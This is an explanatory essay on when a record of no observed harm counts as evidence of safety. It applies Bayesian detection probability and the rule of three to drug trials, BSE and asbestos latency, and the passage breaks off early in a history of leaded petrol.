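# When absence of observed harm is and is not evidence that a technology is safe

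## How a record without harm can count as evidence

People often conclude that a technology is probably safe because millions have used it for years and nobody has seen it do serious harm. Regulators, manufacturers and users reason this way about drugs, building materials, aircraft, investment strategies and software. Their evidence is an *uneventful record*, a period of use in which nobody observed the kind of harm in question. Some uneventful records are strong evidence of safety, but they can look exactly like others that are almost worthless.

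How much an uneventful record counts as evidence of safety depends on how likely it is that somebody would have observed harm by now if the technology were dangerous. That likelihood is the *detection probability*, and many disputes about clean records are about its size. The usual reply to the argument from a clean record is the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which does not hold in general. If it did, a century of safe use would count for no more than a day. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the slogan against people who took the lack of signs of intelligent life elsewhere to mean that there was none. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, used it in 2002 about Iraqi weapons that inspectors had not found.

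### What silence does to the odds

Bayes' rule is the theorem for revising a probability after a new observation, and it is easiest to use here with odds. The odds of danger are the probability that a product is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe, so a 20% chance of danger means odds of 0.25. The rule multiplies the old odds by a *likelihood ratio*: how probable the observation is if the product is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if the product is safe. Write d for the detection probability. A dangerous product leaves a silent record with probability 1 − d. A safe one does no harm, so its record is silent with probability 1. Therefore:

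odds of danger after silence = odds before × (1 − d)

Whenever d is above zero, the multiplier is below one, so a record without observed harm lowers the probability of danger. This refutes the slogan as a general claim, but doesn't establish how much the probability falls.

The same record of no harm is stronger evidence of safety when the detection probability is higher. For the product with a 20% chance of being dangerous, the initial odds of danger are 0.25. If the detection probability is 0.9, observing no harm multiplies those odds by 0.1, giving 0.025, or a probability of about 2.4%. If the detection probability is only 0.05, the multiplier is 0.95, and the probability of danger falls from 20% to about 19%.

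Eliezer Yudkowsky derives the same result differently in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Today's probability must equal the weighted average of the probabilities one would hold after each possible observation. So if seeing harm would raise the probability of danger, seeing none must lower it. In the example with d = 0.9, there is an 18% chance that harm appears, which would raise the probability of danger to 100%, and an 82% chance that none appears, which would lower it to 2.4%. The weighted average is 20%, the starting probability. With d = 0.05, the chance that harm appears is just 1%, so for the average to stay at 20%, seeing none can lower the probability only slightly.

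The proof holds only under conditions that the philosopher Stephens (2011) sets out in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. The reasoner must not already be certain of the hypothesis, the evidence must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the reasoner must use all the relevant background knowledge. Smooth snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear came by, but not for someone who knows that a friend staying there likes to cover up bear tracks. Somebody must also have looked for harm. If nobody has searched for a drug's side effects, Stephens argues, the lack of known side effects is not even slight evidence that it has none. In that case d is zero and the multiplier is one, so the slogan is true, which probably explains some of its appeal.

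Logic textbooks traditionally classify the inference "nobody has shown that it is harmful, so it is harmless" as a fallacy, the *argument from ignorance*. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones. This fits the multiplier, since an argument with a multiplier of 0.95 has the same form as one with a multiplier of 0.1 but is much weaker.

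Tests sometimes raise false alarms, so even a safe product can have a record of apparent harm. If f is the chance of a false alarm, the multiplier becomes (1 − d)/(1 − f). A record without harm is still evidence of safety as long as d is larger than f.

### What has to happen before anyone sees harm

A detection probability of 0.9 is a lot to claim, because harm has to get through several stages before it turns into an observation.

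For a record without harm to count as evidence of safety, the technology must first have had enough *exposure*, meaning use that could have produced harm, measured in people, years, miles, flights or conversations. Enough time must also have passed for harm to become visible. This delay after exposure is the *latency*, and for asbestos it runs to decades. Somebody must be looking in the right place. When CFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, passed safety tests, nobody was looking for the damage they turned out to do to the ozone layer. People must also be able to trace the harm to its cause. The philosopher Stegenga (2016), in *Hollow Hunt for Harms*, imagines a drug that makes each patient gain two pounds. Patient and doctor could easily miss the gain, and could not reliably blame the drug if they noticed it, yet the effect could be serious across millions of users. Finally, some observers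 must survive to report the harm, because a disaster that kills everyone who could have recorded it will not appear in any record.

Each stage has its own probability, given that the harm passed the earlier ones, and the detection probability is the product of all five. Five stages at 0.9 each give about 0.59. Four at 0.9 and one at 0.05 give about 0.03, and a record without harm is then almost no evidence of safety, however high the other four probabilities are. Wide use can therefore mislead, because having ten times as many users does not make detection more likely if the disease takes thirty years to appear and the product is five years old.

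British officials faced this problem with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a cattle disease that emerged in Britain in 1986. Cummings (2015), in *The Use of "No Evidence" Statements in Public Health*, traces how often they told the public that there was no evidence that people could catch it. As late as January 1994, the Chief Medical Officer said there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE caused Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a brain disease in humans. Cummings accepts that these statements were accurate in 1986 and for several years afterwards. But diseases of this family can incubate for decades, so in the first years d, the probability of observing harm if beef was dangerous, was close to zero. In March 1996, Parliament heard that the disease had passed to humans.

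Cummings also describes a case where she thinks the same form of argument was sound. In 1987 Brown and colleagues finished a 15-year study of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in France, reviewed the world's literature on it, and found no sign that scrapie, a related disease of sheep, passes to people. Cummings holds that the inference works when the body of knowledge is closed, meaning that no relevant facts are still to come, and when someone has searched it exhaustively. Both conditions move d towards one. But closure is surely a matter of degree, and a 15-year study is less impressive than it sounds when incubation takes several decades.

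According to Cummings, the scrapie result became the basis of later risk assessments of BSE. Those assessments assumed *exchangeability*, meaning that the cases already observed and the cases still to come are alike enough for one to stand for the other. But BSE was a different disease in a different animal, and people did catch it. Exchangeability is needed even when a record has a detection probability of one. Such a record proves that past use was harmless, but it can still be a poor guide to next year if the dose is higher, the users are older or the manufacturer has changed the product.

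### The rule of three

For harms that strike at random, statisticians can put a number on what a clean record rules out. Suppose each use carries the same probability p of harm, independently of every other use. Then n uses pass without harm with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. Taking 5% as the limit of acceptable surprise, the largest p that fits the record satisfies:

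(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, its rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result called the *rule of three*. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the rate of serious reactions is probably below 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, a group of surgeons in Cologne, applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). None of the series included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12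 in 100, depending on the size of the series. A risk at the top of that range would make the operation unacceptably dangerous, and the published record could not rule it out.

The same formula supplies the detection probability. A harm with rate p shows up at least once in n uses with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. So 1,500 clean patients are worth very different amounts depending on what "dangerous" means:

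| Rate of harm if the drug is dangerous | Chance of at least one case in 1,500 patients | Probability of danger after no cases, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 95% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 5.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 17.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5% | 19.8% |

A reaction in 1 patient in 10,000 would be a serious problem for a drug with ten million users, because it would mean a thousand cases. The trial does little to rule out a reaction that rare.

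The rule assumes independent trials, a constant rate (which is exchangeability again) and complete observation, and real records often break these assumptions. If the reaction comes from a manufacturing fault, and the 1,500 patients took pills from 30 batches, then there were only 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10%. Stegenga cites a survey by Hazell and Shakir which found that passive surveillance, where doctors and patients volunteer reports of drug reactions, misses 94% of them. Under such surveillance, a record of 1,500 patients would be equivalent to complete observation of only 90, and the limit would rise from 1 in 500 to 1 in 30.

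The limit is also a worst case, not a best guess, as Quigley, Revie and Dawson point out in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. They imagine a hospital that changes its sepsis care and then sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients, where the national rate is 1 in 100. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, which makes the new care look no better than the old. They prefer the formula 2/(5n), which gives a best estimate of 0.8%, and they read this as an improvement. That reading seems too generous. At the old rate of 1%, a group of 50 patients would have no preventable deaths about 60% of the time, so the absence of such deaths is very weak evidence that care improved.

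### Whether to use what one already knows

The rule of three uses only the clean record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback objected in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002) that people nearly always know more than that and should use what they know. They took an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one, but nobody thought a new agent was likely to be that bad. Winkler and his co-authors start from a prior distribution, a spread of belief about the risk before the data, whose average is the old agent's 0.15% and which gives a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the average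 falls to 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%.

They also show that an estimate that is cautious for one purpose can understate the risk when used for another. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. An estimate that used what medical experts knew about the test gave 5.3%. The upper limit produced the lower figure because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result more likely to be false.

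The objection is right in principle, but the result in the contrast-agent example depends mostly on the prior. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, 167 patients would still pass without a reaction about 78% of the time. Yet the average estimated risk falls to about a seventh of its starting value, because the chosen prior puts most of its weight on risks very close to zero. A radiologist who was confident that the two agents were alike, with a prior worth 5,000 patients of experience, would have lowered the estimate only from 0.15% to about 0.145%. Winkler and colleagues do vary the strength of the prior in this way, and the upper limit never exceeds 0.4%, so their complaint that 1.8% is too high still holds. But all these priors assume that the old agent is a fair guide to the new one. A technology with no close predecessor has no such guide, so the crude limit of 3/n is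 harder to improve on.

### Rate and size

A clean record puts an upper limit on how often harm is likely to occur, but gives no information about how bad the harm would be. Suppose two plants have each run for 1,500 days without an accident. The worst accident at the first would injure one worker, while the worst at the second would kill 10,000 people in the town next door. The rule of three gives both plants the same limit of 1 accident in 500 days. For the second plant, that limit allows up to 20 expected deaths a day. To lower it to one expected death a year through its record alone, the plant would have to run for about 11 million days, or 30,000 years, without an accident.

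Plant engineers instead rely on containment, testing parts to destruction, and understanding what could go wrong. For harms of that size, these are the only arguments for safety available, and a record without harm adds very little to them.

### Studies that are weak at finding harm

Detection probability depends partly on luck and circumstance, and partly on choices made by the people who design studies. A study's *power* is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Stegenga separates a drug trial's power to find benefits from its power to find harms, and argues that trial designers routinely increase the first in ways that reduce the second.

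Clinical trials can miss a drug's harms because of ordinary design choices. Designers enrol enough patients to show the benefit, which is often too few to show a rare and severe harm. They end the trial when the benefit should have appeared, which for some antidepressant trials is a matter of weeks. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) stunts children's growth by as much as 2 cm, but researchers found this only three years into treatment. Designers also leave out old people, pregnant women and patients with other illnesses because a uniform group gives cleaner data, but these are the patients a drug is most likely to hurt. One large trial, ASSENT-2, excluded anyone with a disorder that the investigator thought put them at increased risk. This protected those patients, but it made the trial less able to find harm that the drug would do to similar people later. Such exclusions also damage exchangeability,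 since doctors go on to prescribe the drug to the kinds of patients the trial left out.

Stegenga reports that Tsang, Colley and Lynd calculated the power to detect serious harms for a group of trials that had reported no statistically significant serious harm, and found values from 0.07 to 0.37. Such tests conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the likelihood ratio for the weakest trial is 0.93/0.95, or about 0.98. The weakest trial's result would lower a 20% suspicion of danger to 19.7%, and the strongest trial's would lower it to about 14%. A reader who saw "no significant harms" would probably have found either result far more reassuring.

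Stegenga's running example is rosiglitazone, once the best-selling drug for type 2 diabetes. The individual trials were too small to reveal that it raised the risk of heart attacks, which Nissen and Wolski found by pooling them in 2007. The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, funded its own large trial, RECORD, to answer the charge. RECORD's main outcome combined deaths and hospital admissions for any cardiovascular cause, so the many admissions unrelated to the drug made an increase in related ones harder to detect. Its entry rules also selected patients whose heart attack rate was about 40% lower than that of comparable people outside the trial.

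Stegenga picks his examples from drugs that later proved harmful, so the examples cannot show how often a trial that finds no harm is misleading. Many drugs pass weak trials and turn out to be safe. The power calculations do not have this problem because they depend on a trial's design, and a power of 0.07 is poor even if the drug turns out to be safe.

### When people treat silence as a bad sign

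Some people make the opposite mistake and treat a lack of harm as a sign of danger. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California* (1942), Warren called the absence of sabotage in the state since the war began "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He was speaking to a congressional committee in San Francisco on 21 February, two days after President Roosevelt signed the order that allowed the army to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. He thought saboteurs were waiting for a set date, as the attackers of Pearl Harbor had, because scattered acts beforehand would have alerted the authorities.

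Warren was right that a careful conspiracy would keep quiet. But a population with no conspiracy would keep quiet at least as reliably, so the likelihood ratio for a conspiracy cannot rise above one. Warren would certainly have counted an act of sabotage as evidence of a plot, so the lack of sabotage had to count against a plot, however slightly. He made the same mistake again in the same testimony. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever informed them of disloyalty, and all had answered no. Warren found this "almost unbelievable" and did not consider that there might have been nothing to report.

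The US Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, which Congress set up in 1980, found no documented act of sabotage, espionage or fifth-column activity by a Japanese American or resident Japanese alien on the West Coast. The government had removed 120,000 people. Warren's inference would have been bad even if the Commission had found a plot, because he reasoned badly from what he knew at the time.

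A lack of alarms or incidents can be a bad sign, but only where safe conditions normally produce some. If a factory's gas alarms go off falsely every week and then stop for a month, the wiring may have failed and should be checked. In such cases, f is larger than d in the multiplier. Nothing in Warren's testimony suggests that a loyal population would have committed more sabotage than a disloyal one.

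A small part of his thought is correct. Suppose the prior probability of a plot is 10%, split evenly between patient plotters who would wait for a signal and impatient plotters who would have acted by February with a probability of 80%. After two and a half months of quiet, the probability of any plot falls to about 6.3%, but the probability of a patient plot rises slightly, from 5% to 5.2%, because an impatient plot has become much less likely. Similarly, years without harm from a technology make danger less likely overall, especially danger that is quick, common and easy to see. A growing share of the remaining risk therefore comes from harms that are slow, rare or hard to trace.

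## Asbestos: harm that takes decades to appear

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that does not burn, and twentieth-century manufacturers put it into pipe insulation, brake linings, cement sheets and thousands of other products. Its dust causes several diseases, which appear after different delays. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that can kill, can be detected on examination after several years of dusty work. Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after first exposure. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within about a year, takes around 40 years on average to appear. A factory that opened in 1910 could therefore have had many cases of asbestosis by 1930 but none of mesothelioma.

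### Scarred lungs, 1898 to 1931

Large-scale asbestos mining began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and warnings followed within twenty years. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's history for the European Environment Agency, begins with Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors. In 1898 she listed asbestos work among four dusty trades with an "easily demonstrated danger" to health. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said he was the only one of the ten people in his workroom who was still alive.

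Murray described the case in 1906 to a government inquiry into compensation for industrial diseases. He added that the disease was now less likely because factories were said to take considerable trouble over the dust. The inquiry left asbestos out, and nobody checked what had happened to the nine workmates. That same year, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile works, also to little effect. Insurers in the United States and Canada acted sooner, and by 1918 were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

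Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and Price, a factory inspector, published the first health study of British asbestos workers in 1930. They examined 363 people and found asbestosis in about a quarter. Nobody with less than four years in the job had it, compared with 66% of those with twenty years or more.

A survey of recent recruits would therefore have found no disease in a trade that scarred the lungs of most people who stayed. A survey of long-serving workers was very likely to detect it. If ten people with twenty years' service had all had clear lungs, that would have been strong evidence against a danger of this size, because the chance of that result at a disease rate of 66% is about 1 in 50,000. Turner Brothers had run an asbestos factory in Rochdale since 1880, so somebody could probably have done this survey decades earlier.

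The government responded in 1931 with rules on dust control, medical checks and compensation. The rules covered only parts of manufacturing and left out the people who fitted and removed asbestos products. Gee and Greenberg count two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968.

### The cancers

From the mid-1930s, doctors in several countries reported lung cancer in people with asbestosis. Germany made the combination a compensable disease in 1943, but elsewhere the link remained disputed, partly because a few case reports cannot establish a rate. Three in-house investigations at an asbestos company in Rochdale found no evidence of lung cancer in asbestos workers, but the company's doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil".

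In 1953 Turner Brothers asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to study its workers. Doll followed 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years where they were likely to breathe asbestos dust. The review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that 39 of them died, compared with 15.4 expected from national death rates, and that 11 died of lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected. The company's directors tried to suppress the findings, but Doll published them in 1955.

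The evidence on mesothelioma came from South Africa, where Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand (1960), in *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province*, described 33 cases from four years. The patients included housewives, cattle herders, farmers, an insurance agent and an accountant, and their medical histories did not suggest exposure to asbestos. The doctors asked where each patient had lived and worked, and found probable contact with crocidolite, or blue asbestos, in 32 of the 33 cases. The accountant had spent his early childhood in a mining district, left at the age of seven, and died of the tumour about 28 years later.

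Wagner and his co-authors had an advantage over Doll because mesothelioma is so rare without asbestos. *Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas* (Ross, 2016) gives a background rate of one or two cases per million people a year, so 33 cases, most of them tied to one district, were bound to stand out once somebody collected them. Lung cancer has a much more common cause, smoking, and a case due to asbestos looks like any other. *Carcinoma and Asbestosis of the Lung* (Owen, 1951) describes a ship's steward of 39 who had kept a greengrocer's shop for fifteen years. His doctors were looking for cancer cells in material from his airways when they noticed the coated fibres that asbestos leaves behind. They asked about earlier jobs only after finding the fibres, and learned that he had spent twelve months in a London asbestos factory twenty years before.

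By 1964 there was little room for doubt that asbestos caused cancer. Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964), in *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*, traced 632 insulation workers from two union branches in the New York area. The men had fairly light and intermittent contact with asbestos, often in materials that contained only 2% to 20% of it, but 45 died of cancer of the lung or its lining, against an expected 6.6. The researchers did not know how much the dead men had smoked, so they calculated that if every man had smoked a pack a day or more and asbestos had no effect, the lung cancer rate would have been about 3.4 times the national rate, compared with the actual 6.8 times.

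### How mesothelioma risk grows with time

After someone first breathes asbestos, the risk of mesothelioma stays close to zero for about ten years. According to Ross, it then rises roughly as the square of the time beyond those ten years. Writing t for the years since first exposure:

yearly risk at year t ∝ (t − 10)²

total cases by year t ∝ (t − 10)³

The cube in the second line comes from adding up the yearly risks. If a group all start work in the same year and we ignore deaths from other causes, (10/40)³, or 1.6%, of the cases expected within 50 years have appeared by year 20, and (20/40)³, or 12.5%, by year 30. Most of the cases appear between years 40 and 50.

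Some epidemiologists prefer the cube of the time since first exposure, without the ten-year delay. That version gives 2.6% by year 20 and 13% by year 30, so the choice makes little difference here.

The chance of seeing at least one case depends on these shares and on how many cases are coming. Suppose a factory's workers will develop 20 mesotheliomas within 50 years. By year 20 the expected number is only 0.3, and the chance that at least one has appeared is about 27%. By year 30 the expected number is 2.5, and the chance is 92%. These are the probabilities of detecting the harm, provided that a doctor recognises the tumour and connects it to the factory. In a workforce heading for 300 cases, about five would have appeared by year 20, so the absence of any cases would already be good evidence. A long latency therefore weakens the evidence most when the workforce is small or scattered.

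### Wittenoom

The blue asbestos mine at Wittenoom in Western Australia is the best-documented case of this delay. Berry, Reid and colleagues (2012) followed 6,489 men and 419 women who had worked for the mining company at some time between 1943 and 1966 (*Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom*). By the end of 2008, 329 of them had developed mesothelioma. The shortest time from starting work to diagnosis was 12 years and 9 months, and the average was 35.4 years.

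| Years since starting work | Share of 50-year total under the square rule | Wittenoom cases so far | Share of Wittenoom's 50-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6% | 15 | 5% |
| 30 | 12.5% | 89 | 28% |
| 40 | 42% | 224 | 72% |
| 50 | 100% | 313 | 100% |

The rule correctly predicts the slow start but places the cases too late. Part of the gap arises because the rule ignores deaths from other causes, and a miner who dies of a heart attack at 65 cannot develop mesothelioma at 75. Follow-up also stopped in 2008, when the last recruits had reached only year 42. The lungs also seem to clear some of the fibres. Researchers used mesothelioma deaths up to 1986 to forecast later ones. Assuming that risk rises as a simple power of time, with no clearance, they expected 509 deaths in men by 2008. When they assumed that the lungs lose 15% of the fibres each year, the forecast was 297, close to the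 actual 302.

The workers went on to develop at least 329 cases of mesothelioma, only 15 of them within twenty years of starting work. The company would have seen even less evidence of harm while the mine was open. Doctors notified the first case in November 1960 and the second in October 1969, three years after the mine closed, so only one case had been notified by the time it shut. About 74% of the workers had stayed for less than a year and only 1.2% for more than ten, so hardly anyone was still employed there when the disease could first appear.

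Early cases also mislead people about how long they need to wait. Brims (2021), in *Epidemiology and Clinical Aspects of Malignant Pleural Mesothelioma*, reports that patients in Western Australia's register diagnosed between 1960 and 1979 had first been exposed to asbestos an average of 26 years earlier. For diagnoses between 2010 and 2019, the average was 52 years. The average rose even though the disease had not slowed down. In 1979, less than 50 years had passed since most heavily exposed people first encountered asbestos, so only the faster cases could be included. Anyone who took 26 years as the latency and assumed the danger had passed after that would have missed most of the harm.

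Wittenoom is a poor guide to the size of the risk elsewhere, because blue asbestos is the most dangerous kind. Ross cites estimates that, for the same exposure, it is about 200 to 500 times as likely to cause mesothelioma as commercial chrysotile, or white asbestos. Most of the asbestos in use was chrysotile. Ross doubts that pure chrysotile causes mesothelioma in humans, but the World Health Organization's cancer agency has classed all three main commercial types of asbestos as carcinogenic.

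### Why workforces looked healthier than they were

Latency was not the only thing that flattered the record. People who are too ill to work leave, so those still at work are healthier than the population around them. Epidemiologists call this the *healthy-worker effect*, and it shows clearly in the New York insulators. Selikoff and his co-authors compared the number who died in each five-year period with the number that national death rates predicted:

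| Period | Deaths from all causes | Expected | Deaths from cancer of the lung or its lining | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–47 | 28 | 39.7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 1948–52 | 54 | 50.8 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1953–57 | 85 | 56.6 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 1958–62 | 88 | 54.4 | 18 | 2.4 |

All 632 men were fit enough to be working in 1942. For the next five years their death rate was about 30% below the national rate, so someone who looked only at total deaths could have concluded that the trade was good for their health. But in those same years they were already dying of lung cancer at more than seven times the national rate. The advantage of starting out fit wore off within about ten years.

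Merewether and Price had the same difficulty, since they examined only current workers. If half of the long-serving workers with asbestosis had already left through ill health, the true rate would have been about 80%, rather than the 66% they found. Deane had recognised the problem in 1898, when she wrote that every unhealthy industry has some old workers who seem to thrive in it. In the 1980s, when Gee was a union safety adviser, workers at British asbestos plants pointed to the healthy pensioners at the annual party as evidence of safety. He and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy", because it overlooks the workers who had died before they could attend.

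The industry's growth also made the safety record look better, because most exposure in a growing industry is recent. World use of asbestos rose fivefold in the thirty years before Selikoff's study, from 500,000 to 2.5 million tons a year. If use had always grown at that pace, about two-thirds of all asbestos use had occurred in the previous twenty years. Of the 1,522 men on the two branches' rolls, 890 had joined after 1942, and Selikoff and his colleagues left them out because their exposure was recent. Including them would have added many healthy years and few cancers, making the danger look much smaller.

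The US Navy and the US Maritime Commission made this mistake during the Second World War. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* describes how they surveyed four shipyards and found three cases of asbestosis among the pipe coverers, all in men whose estimated dust levels were above the recommended limit. The surveyors concluded that the work was safe below that limit. But the great majority of the workers had less than five years' exposure, and Merewether and Price had found no asbestosis before four years even in British factories, so the results would have been much the same if the work had been deadly. Selikoff's insulators worked in the same trade, some of them in shipbuilding.

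Manufacturers also argued that past harm came from past conditions. Murray made this argument in 1906. Knox, the Turner Brothers doctor, and his colleagues repeated it at a New York conference in 1964, suggesting that dust control in Rochdale might have "completely eliminated" the danger to life. Gee and Greenberg call the problem with this argument the "latency lacuna". By the time the effects of one decade's dust are visible, factories have cleaner air, and nobody can show the effects of that air for decades more. By 1964, someone who had joined the Rochdale factory in 1944 had reached only year 20, when 1.6% of mesotheliomas are expected.

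At Wittenoom, workers with the heaviest exposure to asbestos developed mesothelioma at four or five times the rate of those with the lightest, so less dust means less disease. But the group with the lightest exposure was also the largest, and 129 of the 329 cases came from it. Researchers have still not found a level of exposure below which asbestos does no harm.

### Whether anybody could have known

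Inspectors and doctors reported asbestosis from 1898, and Merewether and Price measured it in 1930, so the claim that nobody could have known is false for that disease. From about 1935 there were grounds to suspect that asbestos caused lung cancer, and good statistics were available from 1955. The claim is much closer to the truth for mesothelioma. Doctors saw isolated cases in asbestos workers in the 1940s and 1950s, but a conscientious manager in 1935 could hardly have guessed that a few months' work might kill someone forty years later.

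That manager did know that the dust destroyed lungs, so asbestos already had a record of harm. The record was clear only of diseases that had not had time to appear. Proof of one serious disease should have raised the suspicion of others, and a short period without cases could not have removed that suspicion. Suppose the scarring had persuaded someone that there was a 50% chance of a cancer risk like the one in the factory example above. Twenty years without a mesothelioma there would have lowered that chance only to 42%.

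Gee and Greenberg argue for precaution knowing the outcome, which makes the early warnings look more decisive than they could have seemed at the time. Deane named three other dusty trades in the same report, and the history of one disaster cannot show how often an inspector's warning comes true. Asbestos also had benefits. *The Lancet* argued as late as 1967 that a total ban would be "ludicrous" because the material could save more lives than it endangered. None of this excuses the failure to take the next step in 1906, which was only to find out how nine people had died.

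Earlier and tighter control of asbestos dust to prevent asbestosis would also have reduced cancers of both kinds, including the mesotheliomas that nobody had yet predicted, though it would not have prevented every cancer. Britain's 1969 factory limit did not account for cancer, and the epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one in ten workers would get asbestosis even at the permitted level.

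### Deaths and bans today

Mesothelioma killed 2,146 people in Great Britain in 2024, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026). It killed around 2,500 people a year throughout the 2010s, about ten times as many as in the early 1970s, when British industry still used asbestos widely. The national death count in the early 1970s was therefore a poor guide to the later toll. More than 70% of people who now die of mesothelioma are over 75. With lung cancer and asbestosis included, asbestos still kills around 5,000 people a year in Great Britain, according to *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026* (2026).

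Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos causes mesothelioma, but Britain's full ban took effect only in 1999, and the European Union gave its members until 2005 to ban it. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. More than 60 countries had bans by 2021, according to Brims, but Russia, Kazakhstan, China, Brazil and Zimbabwe still produced an estimated 1.1 million tonnes in 2019.

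The United States Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban asbestos in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the ban in 1991. In 2024 the agency issued a narrower rule that phases out the remaining uses of chrysotile. Chemical industry associations challenged the rule as too strict, and a union and several health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the same court dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026), so the rule stands. The court held that none of the challengers had shown the concrete injury that federal courts require, and therefore did not consider whether the rule was sound.

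Latency was a problem even in that ruling. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) describes how a firefighters' union cited federal data showing that firefighters develop mesothelioma at twice the general rate. The court treated their increased risk as conjecture rather than certain future harm. Firefighters are exposed to asbestos mostly in old buildings, and the 2024 rule does not cover asbestos already in those buildings.

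## Leaded petrol: harm spread too thinly to notice

Lead from petrol did most of its damage without making anyone recognisably ill. It lowered the IQ of millions of children by a few points each, a loss too small for any parent, teacher or doctor to notice in a particular child. By contrast, a doctor who finds a mesothelioma knows that the patient is ill and has good reason to ask about asbestos.

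Chemists at General Motors discovered in 1921 that adding a little tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to petrol stops an engine from "knocking", a fault in how the fuel burns. Engines could then compress their fuel harder and waste less of it. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and Americans bought about 300 million gallons of it in just over two years.

### Deaths that nobody could miss

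Concentrated tetraethyl lead attacks the brain. Five men died at a New Jersey refinery in October 1924, as Kovarik recounts in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, and a public outcry followed. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, describes workers who died in straitjackets and others who tried to brush imaginary insects off their arms. He estimates that 13 to 15 workers died across three plants and that over 300 became psychotic. This harm was almost certain to be detected, because the victims fell ill soon after handling the liquid, in the same few workplaces, and with symptoms that have few other causes.

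The manufacturers suspended sales on 5 May 1925. On 20 May the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, who headed the US Public Health Service, held a conference in Washington. According to the service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he said that no federal law gave the service authority over such products, even if they proved harmful.

Everybody agreed that the factory deaths had to stop, but they disagreed about exhaust fumes. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, calculated that a man on a busy street would breathe in about half a milligram of lead in ten hours. He thought a milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts that a month earlier he had predicted the poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the government noticed it.

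Henderson correctly predicted the delay but overestimated the dose. His calculation implies about 110 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, roughly 100 times the level in American cities in the 1960s. The epidemic of ordinary lead poisoning he feared among people on the street seems never to have happened, and forty years without one was good evidence that leaded petrol would not cause it. But hardly anyone was looking for milder harm, so those years were no evidence against it.

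### A study of 252 men

At the conference's request, Cumming appointed a publicly funded committee of seven experts to report on the danger to the public. In the autumn of 1925, the Surgeon General's committee (1926) had doctors examine 252 men. Most worked in or around Dayton and Cincinnati, Ohio, where some garages had used leaded petrol for years and still had stocks of the additive.

| Men examined | Number | Share with more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash from their faeces |
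|---|---|---|
| Drivers using lead-free petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, lead-free petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 | 83% |

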